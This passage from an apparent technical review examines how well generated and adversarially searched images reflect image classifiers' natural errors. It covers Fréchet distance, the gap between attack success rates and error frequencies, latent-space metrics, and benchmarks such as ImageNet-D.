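When the wrong class was chosen at random, NatADiff's images were closer to ImageNet-A than those from plain guidance. The distances were 78.2 for NatADiff and 89.2 for plain guidance with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, but the gap almost disappeared with ViT-H (93.5 against 95.2). When the wrong class was similar to the true one, NatADiff's images were slightly farther from ImageNet-A than those from plain guidance.

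Collins and colleagues suggest that natural errors often mix features of very different classes, a mix that choosing a similar wrong class doesn't reproduce. The design of ImageNet-A may also explain the result. Hendrycks and colleagues chose its classes to avoid confusions between similar classes, so a set of images in which one dog breed is mistaken for another would look unlike ImageNet-A even if it closely matched classifiers' everyday mistakes.

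Adding features of the wrong class also appears to contribute little to bringing the images closer. When Collins and colleagues removed the steering towards both classes, the distance rose only from 77.3 to 78.9. Removing the image transforms raised it to 81.7. Most of the gain over plain guidance must come from the method's other changes.

#### The unaltered photographs

DiffAttack and ACA came about as close to ImageNet-A as NatADiff did, although neither tries to imitate natural errors. Collins and colleagues say this is because the photographs these attacks edit were already close to ImageNet-A. That explanation contradicts their own table, where the unaltered photographs were at a distance of 94.7 from ImageNet-A, and DiffAttack's edits reduced that distance by about 18 points and ACA's by about 17.

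The inception scores in the last column suggest another explanation. The three sets closest to ImageNet-A have the three lowest scores, and the four farthest away have the four highest. The Fréchet distance and the inception score are both computed with an Inception network. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that confuse ResNet-50, and they probably confuse Inception too, so any set of images that confuses Inception might move closer to ImageNet-A, whatever causes the confusion. This explanation has limits, because NatADiff's visibly damaged images against ViT-H had the lowest inception score of all (15.3) and were still far from ImageNet-A.

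#### What the Fréchet distance can show

The Fréchet distance summarises each set of images by the mean m and covariance C of its features, and compares the summaries:

‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

For a single feature with mean m and standard deviation s, this distance is (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)². Suppose the feature is −1 for half the images in one set and +1 for the other half, while in a second set it follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Both sets have the same mean and standard deviation, so the distance between them is zero, even though the second set has many values near 0 and the first has none.

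A small distance means two sets of images have similar features overall. The calculation uses neither the correct labels nor the classifier's predictions, so it can't show whether the same cue caused both sets of errors. The distance also depends on which objects the images contain, and ImageNet-A covers only 200 classes.

Set size, which may have distorted the SCOOTER scores, also has a large effect here. With the same settings, NatADiff's distance to ImageNet-A was 77.3 for 2,000 images, 212.0 for 150 and 282.7 for 50. Comparing generated sets with edited photographs is therefore risky unless the sets are the same size. NatADiff's distances also can't be compared directly with the distance of about 50 that Hendrycks and colleagues measured between ImageNet-A and ImageNet's much larger validation set.

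Comparing the errors would be a better test. For each class, one could check whether generated and real images lead to the same wrong labels, and whether a cue that raises the error rate on generated images also raises it on new photographs. Wiles and colleagues tried the second check for flies on flowers, but used only 30 photographs.

### Existence and frequency

Even a perfect match in appearance would not show how often such errors occur. Take the classifier from the two-number example, which gets every real input with z between −3 and 0 wrong. Suppose that z follows a normal distribution with mean 2 and variance 1. The share of real inputs that the classifier gets wrong is then

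Φ(−2) − Φ(−5) ≈ 2.3%

A search with no limit on distance can start from any input and move z to just below 0. Its success rate is therefore 100%, while the classifier's error rate, which counts the same errors, is 2.3%.

If the search can move z by at most r, the success rate lies in between. The table also includes a better classifier, which is wrong only when z is between −3 and −1.

| Limit on the search | Success, errors from −3 to 0 | Success, errors from −3 to −1 |
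|---|---|---|
| 0 (no search) | 2.3% | 0.13% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 15.9% |
| 3 | 84.1% | 50.0% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

The better classifier makes about 17 times fewer errors. At a limit of 3, though, the search succeeds against it only 1.7 times less often, and without a limit the difference disappears. A success rate near 100%, which many of the generative attacks reach, therefore gives almost no information about how common the errors are.

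Knowing only that a failure exists can still be useful, and not only to an attacker, because an error rate holds only for the conditions under which it was measured. If a camera moves to a new site and the mean of z falls from 2 to 1, the first classifier's error rate rises from 2.3% to 15.9%. A search could have found the failures between −3 and 0 in advance, even though few of the original inputs fell there.

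### Weighting failures by likelihood

Buzhinsky and colleagues proposed a set of latent-space performance metrics that measure frequency and existence separately. They include:

- *Generation accuracy*: the share of randomly generated images that the classifier gets right. Likely images turn up more often in a random sample, so they count for more.
- *Noise accuracy*: the share of random variations of one image that the classifier gets right.
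- *Adversarial accuracy*: the share of images for which a search finds no error among variations above a chosen likelihood.
- *Adversarial severity*: the average latent distance to the nearest error found, much as in the work of Zhao and colleagues.

Adding noise to a latent vector normally makes it longer, and so less typical of the vectors the generator learned from. To prevent this, they vary a latent vector l with the formula

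l′ = (l + εδ) / √(1 + ε²)

where δ is random noise from a standard normal distribution and ε sets its strength. Both l and δ have variance 1, so their weighted sum has variance 1 + ε², and the division brings it back to 1. If one latent number is 1.2, its noise is −0.4 and ε is 0.5, the new number is (1.2 − 0.2)/1.118, or about 0.89.

Under this formula, the likelihood of a variation depends only on its l-2 distance from the slightly shrunken vector l/√(1 + ε²). Limiting the likelihood therefore limits the latent distance from that point, and PGD can search within that distance.

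One classifier that labels faces as male or female had a generation accuracy of 98.2%. But it kept the right label for only 14.7% of the generated faces when PGD searched for errors within ε = 0.5, about a tenth of the typical length of a latent vector. Random variations seldom produced the errors that PGD found easily. Even for one face that the classifier got wrong, it labeled 82.5% of the random variations correctly.

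Much of this gap follows from the number of dimensions. The latent vectors have 511 numbers, so their typical length is √511, or 22.6, and the distance limit is about 2.26. By the isoperimetric inequality, an error rate of 1.8% means that at least 56% of standard normal vectors lie within that distance of an error. This figure is only a rough guide, because the search starts from the shrunken vector. Still, a classifier that is rarely wrong can have low adversarial accuracy.

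How accurately generated images measure failure frequencies depends on the quality of the generator. For faces, each of the five classifiers had about the same accuracy on generated images as on photographs, within one percentage point. For bedrooms and churches, where the generators were worse, accuracy was 0.9 to 4 points higher on the generated images, so they overstated how well the classifiers performed. A high likelihood in latent space also doesn't guarantee a realistic image. In the searches with ε = 0.5, roughly half of the altered faces had visible flaws, even though their latent vectors were more likely than those of the originals.

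### Benchmarks of generated images

In *ImageNet-D*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) built a counterpart to ImageNet-A from generated images. They used Stable Diffusion to generate images of 113 kinds of object in every combination with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials, with prompts such as "a backpack in the wheat field".

CLIP got 94% to 96% of these images right, compared with 75% of ImageNet's photographs. So most of the unusual combinations were easy, perhaps because a generator tends to draw an object large and clear. To make a hard test, Zhang, Pan and colleagues kept only images that four models all got wrong. Graduate students and then 679 paid workers checked them, which left 4,835 images.

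On this set, ResNet-101, which was not one of the four models, scored 12.6%, compared with 67.7% on ImageNet. Another version of CLIP scored 21.9%. One image of a plunger on a badminton court got the label "tennis racket", an error much like those in ImageNet-A. The images were also filtered in a similar way to ImageNet-A, with a similar effect on how often errors appear. CLIP looks almost perfect on the same generator's images when they are unfiltered, but very inaccurate when they are filtered.

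Filtering with four models instead of one makes the set less dependent on a single network. As more models were used for filtering, the accuracy of models not used for filtering fell, though more slowly after four, which is good evidence that models share errors. Some labels may still be doubtful, because workers could also accept an image if its main object could serve the purpose of the intended one.

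MiniGPT-4, an early chatbot that accepts images, scored about 72%. But it only had to choose between the correct class and the wrong class that CLIP ranked highest, so guessing would have scored 50%.

The audit by Jia and colleagues also included generated images. A genetic algorithm evolved prompts such as "two green dogs wearing clothes stretching on a foggy day" to make a classifier fail on ten kinds of animal. CLIP classified 38.25% of these images correctly. Since the search selected prompts that caused errors, this accuracy is weak evidence of how well CLIP would classify a typical photograph of a dog in fog.

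### Consistency in current models

The strongest models of late 2026 rarely fail on simple tasks, so a single try reveals little about their remaining weaknesses. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 of them on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants.

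The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 86% on a stricter measure, the chance of answering all four questions in a family correctly four times each. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

Most of the best models' remaining errors seem to be repeatable. The five models averaged about 96.9% on one try. If failures were independent across tries, all 16 tries would succeed in only 0.969¹⁶, or about 60%, of families. If each model instead always failed the same few questions, scattered at random among the families, the figure would be 0.969⁴, or 88%. The observed 86% is much closer to the second case. Across all 18 models, Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the shortfall to questions that a model always fails and half to variation between tries.

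About 73% of the wrong answers were visual perception errors, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects. More reasoning helped little with these. In another 8%, the model answered a familiar version of the question and missed the detail that had changed. This resembles a classifier calling a plunger a racket because of the court behind it.

This set is also filtered, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model on a panel of earlier models had failed it. The scores therefore aren't error rates for everyday questions. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the questions were finished, but they failed many of the same questions. On the original questions, a single person was right 90.8% of the time, less often than the best models were on the full set.

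The failures were also specific. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which received 78 wrong answers in 108 tries. The other three questions in that family, which test the same skill, received 11 wrong answers in total.
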